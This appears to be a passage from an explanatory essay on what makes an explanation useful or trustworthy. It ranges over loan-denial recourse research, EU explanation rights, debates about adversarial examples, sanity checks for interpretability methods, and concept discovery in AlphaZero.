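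James Woodward, whose theory of causation underlies the game, would not find this odd, because on his view an intervention only has to be possible in principle. It makes sense to ask what would have happened to the star if it had had half the mass. That is a good reason to count the answer about mass as an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from hearing it.

The game can even give a higher score to a less useful answer. When either thatch or drought is enough to cause a fire, naming the drought scores higher, but Bob can't change the weather. He can replace his roof, so he needs to hear about the thatch to decide what to do.

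### What the decision standard still rules out

The decision standard rules out many explanations if we count only the choices a person really faces. An account of Charlie's childhood, for example, gets no credit if it changes neither Bob's apology nor anything else Bob does, however interesting Bob finds it. If a use anywhere were enough, and every explanation had one, the standard would rule out nothing.

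The standard excludes less with the manipulation game, but an explanation still earns no credit for repeating what the listener already knows or for adding detail that doesn't lead him to a better variable. Once he knows to name the star's mass, for example, an account of how the collapse throws off the outer layers earns no credit. The geometry of the tumbling sticks also earns none, because no intervention could change it, though Harding and colleagues think their framework could extend to mathematical explanation.

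They also suggest that a later version of the game could reward the ability to answer what-if questions in general. That version would reward almost everything that counts as good under the understanding standard, so the two standards would no longer conflict much.

The game is most convincing as a stand-in for choices that the speaker can't list, which is the role Harding and colleagues first give it. A neighbour who asks about a house fire probably has such choices. Astronomers who study supernovae have some too, such as which stars to observe next. Most people who read about a supernova have none, so their points in the game don't stand for anything they will do, and valuing those points anyway means valuing understanding itself.

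### The refused loan applicant

In lending, researchers can measure how often people can act on an explanation. When a model turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know what to change. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as the ability to get a different decision from the same model. Whether an applicant has recourse depends on what information the model uses. Applicants can pay off debts or earn a doctorate, but they can't change their age or give up a doctorate they already have.

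Ustun and colleagues' method searches the changes a particular person could make and finds the easiest one that would make the model approve the loan. In their made-up example, the applicant could get approved by cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. If no permitted change works, the search proves that she has no recourse.

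A person may be unable to act on an explanation even when the model is simple and everyone can inspect it. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three characteristics and approves only people with all three. An applicant who lacks one and can never acquire it will be denied whatever else she does. Ustun and colleagues show that such a rule can be the most accurate one available, so a model can be both accurate and open to inspection and still leave some applicants with no way to get approved.

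They also point out that a list of changes doesn't give the main reasons for the decision. It is closer to the recommendation Alice could have given Bob about his roof. Someone who learns that closing two credit cards would get her the loan may still not know why the cards matter to the lender.

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) looked for people whom a model will reject whatever they do. The model in their small example uses only whether loan applicants are 60 or over and whether they have applied before. Neither answer can change from yes to no. The most accurate model rejects only the 42 people for whom both are true, so none of them can ever get a loan from it, although 15 would have repaid.

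The researchers then trained three common types of model on real credit data. For each person the model refused, they worked out every set of characteristics that person could reach and checked the model's decision on it. The table gives the percentage of refused applicants with no recourse:

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, 5,842 people | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
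| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Kaggle, 120,268 people | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

These are minimum figures for the models tested, because the researchers ruled out only changes that nobody could make. A real applicant may also be held back by a sick parent or a low-paid job.

Software that suggests changes can hide the problem. On the FICO data, a program called DiCE gave impossible suggestions to 42.1 percent of the applicants refused by the XGBoost model. When the researchers gave another program only simple constraints, it seemed to find recourse for about 99 percent of the applicants refused by logistic regression, but more than a fifth of those refused had none.

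Even when an applicant can't change a decision, the lender can help by choosing a different model. On the FICO data, choosing XGBoost over random forest would leave fewer people without recourse, with about the same accuracy. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds and describes whole groups whose members all get a decision they can't change. A regulator could act on such a description at once, though it is of little practical use to most people in the group.

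### Reasons that lead nowhere

In the United States, lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders often choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. But a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction even if the applicant cannot usefully change it.

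In one of their examples, a model approves only the 40 of 160 applicants (25 percent) who are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. Consider a 65-year-old with less than $60,000. SHAP averages the effect of revealing each of her features over the possible orders. Revealing her age first lowers the chance of approval from 25 percent to zero, and revealing her savings then changes nothing. If her savings are revealed first, they account for the whole drop and her age changes nothing. SHAP therefore attributes half of the drop to her age and half to her savings.

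This is correct in one sense, because either feature was enough for a refusal, and Harding and colleagues count both causes as contributing in such cases. But suppose she hears only about the savings and decides to build them up. If the effort is a loss of 3 points and the loan would be a gain of 10, she ends up 3 points worse off and still has no loan. She also understands the model less well, so she will probably give the wrong answer if asked whether it would approve a 65-year-old with $60,000 in savings.

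Cheon and colleagues propose choosing which features to cite by their responsiveness, which is the share of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always leads to approval, while his age scores 0.

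With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0 percent of refused applicants could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8 percent would have to change several together, and 22.2 percent had no recourse. Each explanation cited four features, but in 77.3 percent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 percent of LIME explanations, changing just one of them would not have been enough for approval.

Those figures make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because changing a single feature would not have been enough for the other 59 percent of applicants. Among those for whom it would have been enough, SHAP cited at least one such feature for about 55 percent and LIME for about 18 percent, which is still poor. Removing features that nobody can change helped only a little, cutting SHAP's overall failure rate from 77.3 to 70.3 percent.

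Even a responsive feature can mislead people who don't know which way to change it. One applicant in the Kaggle data had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only income change that could have led to approval was a decrease of at least 581, which few people would guess.

When an applicant cannot change the decision, Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. This prevents false hope, but it goes too far. Being told "We refuse everyone over 60" would stop a 65-year-old applicant from saving in vain to qualify, give her grounds for a complaint, and might lead her to try a different lender.

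### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions with power over people's lives owe them explanations because people need to be able to speak up for themselves. This includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Recourse research is mostly about planning, but someone with no recourse can still use an explanation to hold a lender to account.

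Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to look for welfare fraud. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half. The algorithm would calculate his income as $1,000 every fortnight and might wrongly flag him as owing money. He can't change what he earned, but an explanation of the method would show him the mistake.

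People need the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and employers who used personality tests turned him down every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people without a lawyer in the family would have known to file one. They could not have disputed the test without being told why employers thought it was relevant.

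Such an explanation can be simple. Vredenburgh asks for a general description of the rule, not a record of every calculation. Zerilli goes further in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, arguing that an explanation often doesn't need to match how the system computes its answer. It can be enough for the explanation to give recognisable reasons and track the system's behaviour. This standard is reasonable only if the explanation tracks behaviour in the case at hand. In Cheon's example, "Applicants with more savings do better" is a fair summary for people under 60 but false for the 65-year-old woman.

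*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. If that is right, institutions would sometimes be allowed to refuse to give a good explanation, but explanations would still be just as useful to the people who got them.

### The law in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* reports that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the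 procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right covering decisions based on the output of many high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's credit. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording doesn't require the lender to say what the applicant could change or why its rule is fair.

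It isn't clear how much people can do with Article 86 yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the Act's amended timetable, under which most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the main rules on these high-risk systems. The delayed rules include those on which systems count as high-risk, so a lender might argue that the right doesn't cover any system until then. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies also have a grace period before they must tell people that such a system is involved. People who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask for an explanation of it.

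### Do people want information they can't use?

Planning, complaining and apologising are all uses of an explanation. If people also seek information they have no use for, that is some evidence that they value knowing for its own sake.

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. The holiday was bought by 54 percent of those told to imagine they had passed and 57 percent of those told to imagine they had failed. Among those told that the result was due in two days, only 32 percent bought it, and 61 percent paid to wait. Most of those who paid were apparently buying news that would not change their decision. Tversky and Shafir suggest that the students wanted a reason for going. They could go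 to celebrate a pass or to console themselves after a failure, but they had neither reason until they knew the result.

Different students answered each version, so the experiment can't show that any particular student would have bought the holiday either way. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Daniel Bennett and colleagues removed this doubt by letting 80 people pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early. People gave up considerable sums to find out, even though learning the outcome early could not affect what they won.

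Curiosity can also make people worse off. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people waiting in a room with ten prank pens, some of which gave an electric shock. People clicked about five pens on average when they couldn't tell which ones gave shocks, compared with about three when the pens were labeled.

Wanting to know a fact, such as a lottery result or a shock, is different from wanting to know why, though. Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo (2020) studied "why" questions in *A Functional Approach to Explanation-Seeking Curiosity*. People were most curious when they expected to learn something from the answer and when they expected the answer to be useful. As Lombrozo's account of simplicity and breadth suggested, people may enjoy learning because it so often turns out to be useful.

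People sometimes avoid information even when they could use it. Oster and colleagues found that few people at risk of Huntington's disease took the genetic test before they had symptoms, although it was cheap and accurate. Untested people tended to be optimistic and to plan as if they didn't have the disease.

### Which true explanation, and who wants it

The understanding standard is right that an explanation doesn't get worse because the listener can't act on it. The 65-year-old who learns that her age caused the refusal understands it just as well as a regulator who learns the same thing, even if only the regulator can change the rule.

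But there are many true things to tell her. The model refuses everyone over 60 because 50 of the 70 people over 60 in its data failed to repay. There are also reasons why those people failed to repay, and why the lender let the model use age at all. Each of these explanations would help her answer different what-if questions. The understanding standard gives no obvious reason to start with one of them, but her own concerns do. If she wants to complain, she needs to know why the lender uses age. If she is worried that she mismanaged her money, she needs to hear that more savings would have made no difference, though she may do nothing with that answer except stop blaming herself.

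The understanding standard also doesn't settle whether to tell someone a truth that will only hurt. Its defenders can separate the quality of an explanation from the decision to give it, as in the case of Bob's insurance fraud, but the doctor or lender still has to make that harder decision. Genetic clinics usually offer counselling before a Huntington's test and let people decline the result. A lender could likewise offer the 65-year-old an explanation and let her decide whether she wants it.

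## How to tell a new explanation from noise

The lender could confirm its explanation by looking up the rule for refusing the 65-year-old. A new explanation is less certain because the pattern it describes may be noise, an apparent pattern produced by chance or by the method of analysis rather than by the thing being explained.

### New to whom?

An explanation is new to an audience if it tells them something they don't know and couldn't easily work out from what they do know. A theorem can be new to mathematicians even though it follows from axioms they already accept, because deriving it can be hard. The reason we always see the same face of the moon is new to most children, though every astronomer already knows it.

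It's tempting to measure novelty by surprise, which information theory defines as follows:

Surprise in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so any result carries 100 bits of surprise. Someone could watch new tosses for a year, find each set of 100 as surprising as the first, and be no better at predicting the next toss. A new explanation, unlike a random sequence, also has to hold for cases beyond the ones that suggested it.

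### Three kinds of strange pattern

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots of apparent brain activity. A scan consists of thousands of tiny volumes, and if each gets its own statistical test, some will appear active by chance. The researchers wanted to show that analysts must correct for the number of tests. But according to *Go Figure* (2025), the study's only figure shows the results before the correction, which has led many readers to misunderstand the study.

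Chance is only one source of false patterns. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) distinguishes noise, which arises by chance, from artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when our instruments interact with the world. For example, engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. People can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but it misleads them about the signal's height. Buckner notes that it might help someone time heartbeats but endanger a patient if used to set a pacemaker's voltage.

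A strange pattern may also be real but beyond human perception. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us can look vivid to a bird.

### The dispute over adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model misclassify it. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see led a model to label a panda as a gibbon. Many researchers took such mistakes as a sign that the models were relying on noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the models had found real patterns that people can't see.

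A feature of an image is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change. Ears, for example, are a robust sign of a dog. A faint pattern of pixels that is more common in photographs of dogs might be useful but not robust, because a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

The researchers tested the idea on small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a model put it in a different class, then labeled it as that class. A typical result looks to a person like a clear picture of a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs, where guessing would score 10 percent.

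| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every member of a class | 43.7% |

The last row is the most striking. If every image that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", a model that learns from what people can see will mislabel real dogs. The new model could do well only by learning from the alterations, so they must have contained information about real cats.

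Eric Wallace objected that the alterations came from a model trained on correct labels, whose knowledge could have leaked into the new model. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the non-robust features could have leaked, so those features must still be useful.

Buckner answers that a useful pattern may still be an artefact, like the overshoot. He recommends triangulation, which sociologists use when they don't fully trust any of their methods. They ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

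*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) in effect did this by training models on robust or non-robust features alone and comparing the results with those from ordinary images. On one dataset, models trained in the usual way, on labelled images, reached 65 percent of their normal accuracy with non-robust features and 88 percent with robust ones. Diffusion models, which learn by restoring images that have random noise added, reached only 14 percent with non-robust features but 86 percent with robust ones. Both sets of features came from models trained on labels, so their origin can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

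That's good evidence against treating the features as ordinary facts about cats and dogs, but it doesn't prove that they are artefacts. For example, people with three types of colour receptor could compare observations indefinitely without confirming what a bird with four sees.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found more than one kind of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points. If an altered image also changed the copies' classification, the alteration had probably affected a feature of the data. If not, it had exploited a quirk of one model, which they call a bug. They also flipped, cropped and rotated the images slightly. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 percent of the time, but about 86 percent of those designed to fool only one copy returned to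 the correct label. Very small alterations often relied on bugs, while larger ones relied mostly on features. However, the copies had the same design, so they could also have shared quirks caused by it.

Even the non-robust features may be a mixture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes between small patterns entangled with things people recognise and accidents of a particular dataset. Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attributing much of the problem to networks packing more features into their internal activity than it has room to keep apart. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier theory by proposing that training against attacks makes a model drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack in.

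If Ilyas and colleagues are right, no explanation of a model's outputs can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model depends on such features. Buckner agrees that explanations based on these features would probably never feel satisfying, but points out that they could still be precise and accurate. Judged by how much they improve human understanding, they would add little until someone found a way to make the patterns visible, as false-colour photographs show ultraviolet light.

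### Run the method where there is nothing to find

The dead salmon example suggests an easy first test, which is to run the method on a system that has nothing to explain. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the real system deserves little trust.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this test well known in AI research. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. The researchers replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, and in a second test trained a model on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods, including the plain gradient, gave clearly different maps. In the first test, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map with random weights as with learned ones. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces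 outlines without using a model.

A saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the test images, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object in the trained model but not in the random one. If a photograph shows only a bird, any method may have little else to highlight.

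Researchers have recently applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity into features. Researchers often have an AI model write a label for each feature, then check how well the label predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from language models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. The random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few, which makes them easy to label. The scores did not reflect that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words.

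In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version that matched the trained ones, training could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, so some learning was possible. Their experiment on artificial data made from 3,200 known features is harder to dismiss. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while accounting for 71 percent of the variation in the data.

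*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers used to read a fact from a model's internal activity. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but they didn't significantly beat probes on random networks at any layer, presumably because words like "awful" are still detectable after a random network has scrambled them. In another model's final layers, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places clearly beat the random baseline, so some probe results do pass the test.

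The choice of random comparison can reverse the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two reasonable analyses lead to different claims about circuits, the parts of a network that are thought to produce a particular behaviour. Across all circuit sizes, 73 percent of pairs of analyses disagreed for discovered circuits and 68 percent for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked worse than random. But very large random circuits include every component and can lead to only one claim, which lowers the rate of disagreement for random circuits. With size held fixed, the rates were 27 percent for discovered circuits and 42 percent for random ones. One cautious response, from *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), is to use several kinds of random comparison and accept only results that beat the strictest.

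The same test works outside AI. A historian who thinks bad harvests cause wars can shuffle the years of the harvests and see how often an equally strong link appears. If one rarely does, the original link is unlikely to come from the method alone, but it still might not be causal, because harvests and wars might both depend on the weather.

### Test it on fresh data

People who try many ideas on the same data will find some that fit by luck. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 10 are real. Their test detects a real pattern 80 percent of the time (its power) and passes a false one 5 percent of the time (its threshold).

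Share of passes that are real = (real × power) ÷ (real × power + false × threshold)

The first test passes 8 real patterns and about 50 false ones. The researchers can then retest the survivors on new data:

| Stage | Real patterns left | False patterns left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the first test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After an independent retest | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
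| After a third test | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

After the last test, nearly all the remaining patterns are real, but the tests have also eliminated about half of the real ones. The share that is real depends heavily on how plausible the candidates were at the start. If only 1 in 1,000 had been real, the share would have been under 2 percent after the first test and about 20 percent after the second. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for strange explanations, without treating strangeness itself as a fault.

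The retest has to use independent data, because any coincidence that suggested the idea will still be in the original data. New data won't expose an artefact, though, because artefacts are by definition reproducible. A scratch on a lens, for example, appears in every new photograph. Early AI image generators produced faint checkerboards in picture after picture until researchers traced them to a setting in the step that builds up the image.

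Collecting the new data with a different instrument is therefore better than collecting more with the same one. Buckner warns that people may not know what to vary until they know which settings produce an artefact.

### Change the proposed cause

The falling barometer would pass every test so far, and only an intervention would show that it doesn't cause storms. But a badly chosen intervention can mislead too, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows:

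- A = Input
- B = Input
- Output = 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise

One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still matches the input, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes the same about B. Their explanations fit equally well and are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 is a more informative test. The output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves only the explanation that includes both. The same reasoning applies to house fires if either thatch or drought is enough to cause one. In this example we know which interventions to try, but finding the right ones in a large network is difficult.

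Interventions need random comparisons too. When Korznikov and colleagues tested whether people could use features to make targeted changes to a model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two comparisons. The first is an intervention along a random direction in the model's activity. The second is stricter and repeats the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels, to check whether the procedure produces an effect by itself.

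An intervention can also show that a variable matters without showing that its label is right. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label may describe the texts in which a feature is most active without naming what the feature causes. In much of science, nobody can carry out the intervention, as with Wegener's theory of continental drift.

### Does it shorten the description?

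Another test needs only the data. If an explanation captures a real pattern, people can use it to describe the data more briefly. Statisticians call this idea minimum description length, and its simplest form has two parts:

Total length = length of the explanation + length of the data given the explanation

The explanation passes if this total is shorter than a description of the data without it.

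Suppose someone records whether each of 1,000 days was wet or dry, and half were wet. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose the rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right 90 percent of the time and takes 50 bits to state. Someone who knows the rule has to record only the exceptions, which takes about 469 bits. The rule and the exceptions together take about 519 bits, 481 fewer than the plain list.

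If the days had been coin tosses, no rule of this kind would have helped. A rule that lists every toss would fit them perfectly, but it would be as long as the data.

The formula also accounts for how many explanations people tried. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which count toward the explanation's length. If people fix how they measure length before seeing the data, random tosses have less than a one in a million chance of allowing a saving of 20 bits or more.

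However, a real but weak pattern can fail the test. If the weather rule were right only 55 percent of the time, the exceptions would take 993 bits, and the total of 1,043 bits would be longer than the plain list. The rule would need nearly 7,000 days of records to make the description shorter than the list. Artefacts often pass, because a scratch that appears in every photograph only has to be described once.

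A deeper problem is that length depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. "Emeralds are grue" is as short as "emeralds are green", and it fits every observation made before that date equally well. It looks longer only when we translate it into our own words. Quine suggested that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that mostly works, but Buckner points out that this gives us no reason to think other ways of sorting the world are useless to science.

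The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber adapted the test to measure what is interesting. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed rewarding a learner for improvement in compression:

Reward = length of the data before learning − length of the same data after learning

The length includes whatever the learner has to store. Someone who discovers the weather rule gets a reward of 481 bits, but only once. Coin tosses are pure noise, which has the greatest possible surprise, but they earn no reward because they take 1,000 bits to describe both before and after learning. A blank wall earns no reward either, because the learner could already describe it in a few bits.

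The reward fits the definition of novelty well because it depends on what the learner already knows, but it also depends on what the learner can learn. A coded message looks like random letters to anyone without the key, so it would earn no reward until someone broke the code. A real pattern that people can't yet grasp would also look random.

### Predictions that nobody built in

A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through almost any ten points, so fitting ten points isn't evidence that the curve is right. If it also passes through an eleventh point that nobody used to draw it, that is some evidence.

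The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes this way. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch it after each failure. In one of his examples, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict correctly that a comet would return around 1758.

John Maynard Keynes thought it doesn't matter whether a theory was proposed before or after the evidence for it was found, since the logical relation between a theory and a fact doesn't depend on dates. Suppose two scientists independently arrive at the same theory, one before an experiment and the other after it. It would be odd to say that the result supports the first scientist's theory more than the second's.

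Lipton argued that predicting a result has a limited advantage over explaining one already known. A scientist who already knows a result may have forced the theory to fit it, which is impossible if the result is still unknown to them. On this view, when the scientist learned the result matters only as evidence of how the theory was made. If we can see that nobody adjusted the theory to fit an old fact, that fact supports it as well as a successful prediction would.

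Elie Zahar proposed that a fact counts as novel for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's 1915 theory gave the right amount without any number chosen to fit it, and most physicists count this as strong support. Zahar's definition is a better test than Lakatos's original one, but it requires people to know how a theory was constructed, which scientists don't always remember or say.

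Successful prediction is also weaker evidence against artefacts than against chance. The features that Ilyas and colleagues studied predict the labels of photographs that were not used in training, but this did not establish what the features are. Successful predictions about a different kind of evidence are more convincing. For example, the magnetism of the sea floor supported continental drift, a theory first based on coastlines and fossils.

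### Could the details be different?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil them. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is easy to vary because nothing about winter requires these gods, or grief instead of anger. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have changed the story to fit.

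The modern explanation of the seasons is that the earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees. Without the tilt, the explanation no longer accounts for the seasons, and changing the size of the tilt changes the predicted length of summer days. The tilt also means that the two hemispheres must have opposite seasons.

This advice is useful because people can apply it to a new idea before collecting any data. It overlaps with the compression test, since a detail that could be anything lengthens the explanation without helping to compress the data. But Deutsch gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and people may find their own theories harder to vary than other people's. Good theories can also leave some details open. The standard model of particle physics contains roughly twenty numbers that physicists have to measure because the theory doesn't fix them.

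A false explanation can be hard to vary. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that there were six planets because there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, to fit in the gaps between their orbits. Geometry allows no sixth solid, so he could hardly have adjusted the number. The discovery of a seventh planet, Uranus, in 1781 showed that he was wrong.

### What each standard does about noise

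The decision standard filters out chance patterns, because relying on one will help Bob no more on new cases than a coin toss would. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that putting a finding from AI research to practical use provides evidence that it reflects the model rather than an artifact of the analysis. They want researchers to show that acting on the finding works better than simpler methods, such as rewording a prompt, and leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact.

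This filter lets some noise through. Payoffs can rise for reasons unrelated to an explanation's content, as they did when people judged hotel reviews better with randomly highlighted words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that tests of usefulness, like other tests, can mislead without a random comparison. Adding a group that sees a meaningless explanation would fix this, because only the difference between the groups would count.

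The filter also removes ideas that are true but not yet useful. Few people in 1912, for example, could have done anything with continental drift. Orgad and colleagues accept David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will lead to action, but they still want usefulness to be one of the measures. That seems right for a field as a whole, but it gives little help in judging a single new idea.

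The understanding standard has no such filter. Under it, an explanation gets credit for the what-if questions it lets people answer correctly, but when the explanation is new, nobody has a list of correct answers. A feeling of understanding can't replace that list, because irrelevant brain scans can produce the feeling too. The answers have to come from fresh data and interventions. It makes sense to use these before anyone spends time learning the idea, much as the researchers who searched a chess program for new ideas filtered them before showing any to grandmasters.

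People can also reasonably demand less proof for a decision than for a claim to understand. A pattern that passes the first test of the 1,000 candidates has a 14 percent chance of being real. If acting on a real pattern gains 10 points and acting on a false one loses 1, the expected gain is about half a point, so the pattern is worth acting on. But someone who added such patterns to a textbook would be wrong about six times out of seven.

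## New ideas taken from AI systems in chess, Go and language

Programs now play chess and Go far better than any person, so people can use them to check even a new idea. Researchers can see whether people who study a program's moves get better at finding similar ones.

### Searching AlphaZero for ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found that its neural network encodes many concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players don't use, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

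When AlphaZero chooses a move, its network suggests candidates and estimates who is winning, while a search follows many possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and a lot of worse ones. At each position in a line, the activity inside the network is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights for those numbers, and look for weights that give the preferred line a higher score than a worse one at every step:

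Concept = the smallest v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity in the worse one. To calculate v · z, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The smallest v is the one whose weights have the lowest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. (The search also needs a minimum margin between the lines, because otherwise a v made entirely of zeros would do.)

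Suppose the network had only three numbers and each line had two steps:

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |

With a margin of 1, the smallest v is (0, 0.5, 0). The preferred line then scores 2 and 2.5, and the worse line scores 0.5 and 1.5. The concept is whatever the second number stands for, and the researchers can find it without knowing what that is. Each layer they searched in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 numbers.

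AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In that case the researchers reverse the inequality. If two lines are about equally good, the choice may be arbitrary, so they ignore the pair. They also compare the chosen line with several worse lines that branch off at different points, so v is less likely to reflect a coincidence.

The researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 percent against the weaker. This method favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training, which are more likely to be sophisticated.

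### Two filters

Many of the candidates were things that players already knew, or fitted only a single position. To be worth teaching, a concept has to help with positions that the learner hasn't seen. Schut and colleagues tested this on a weaker network, an earlier version of AlphaZero, by measuring how often it agreed with the final version:

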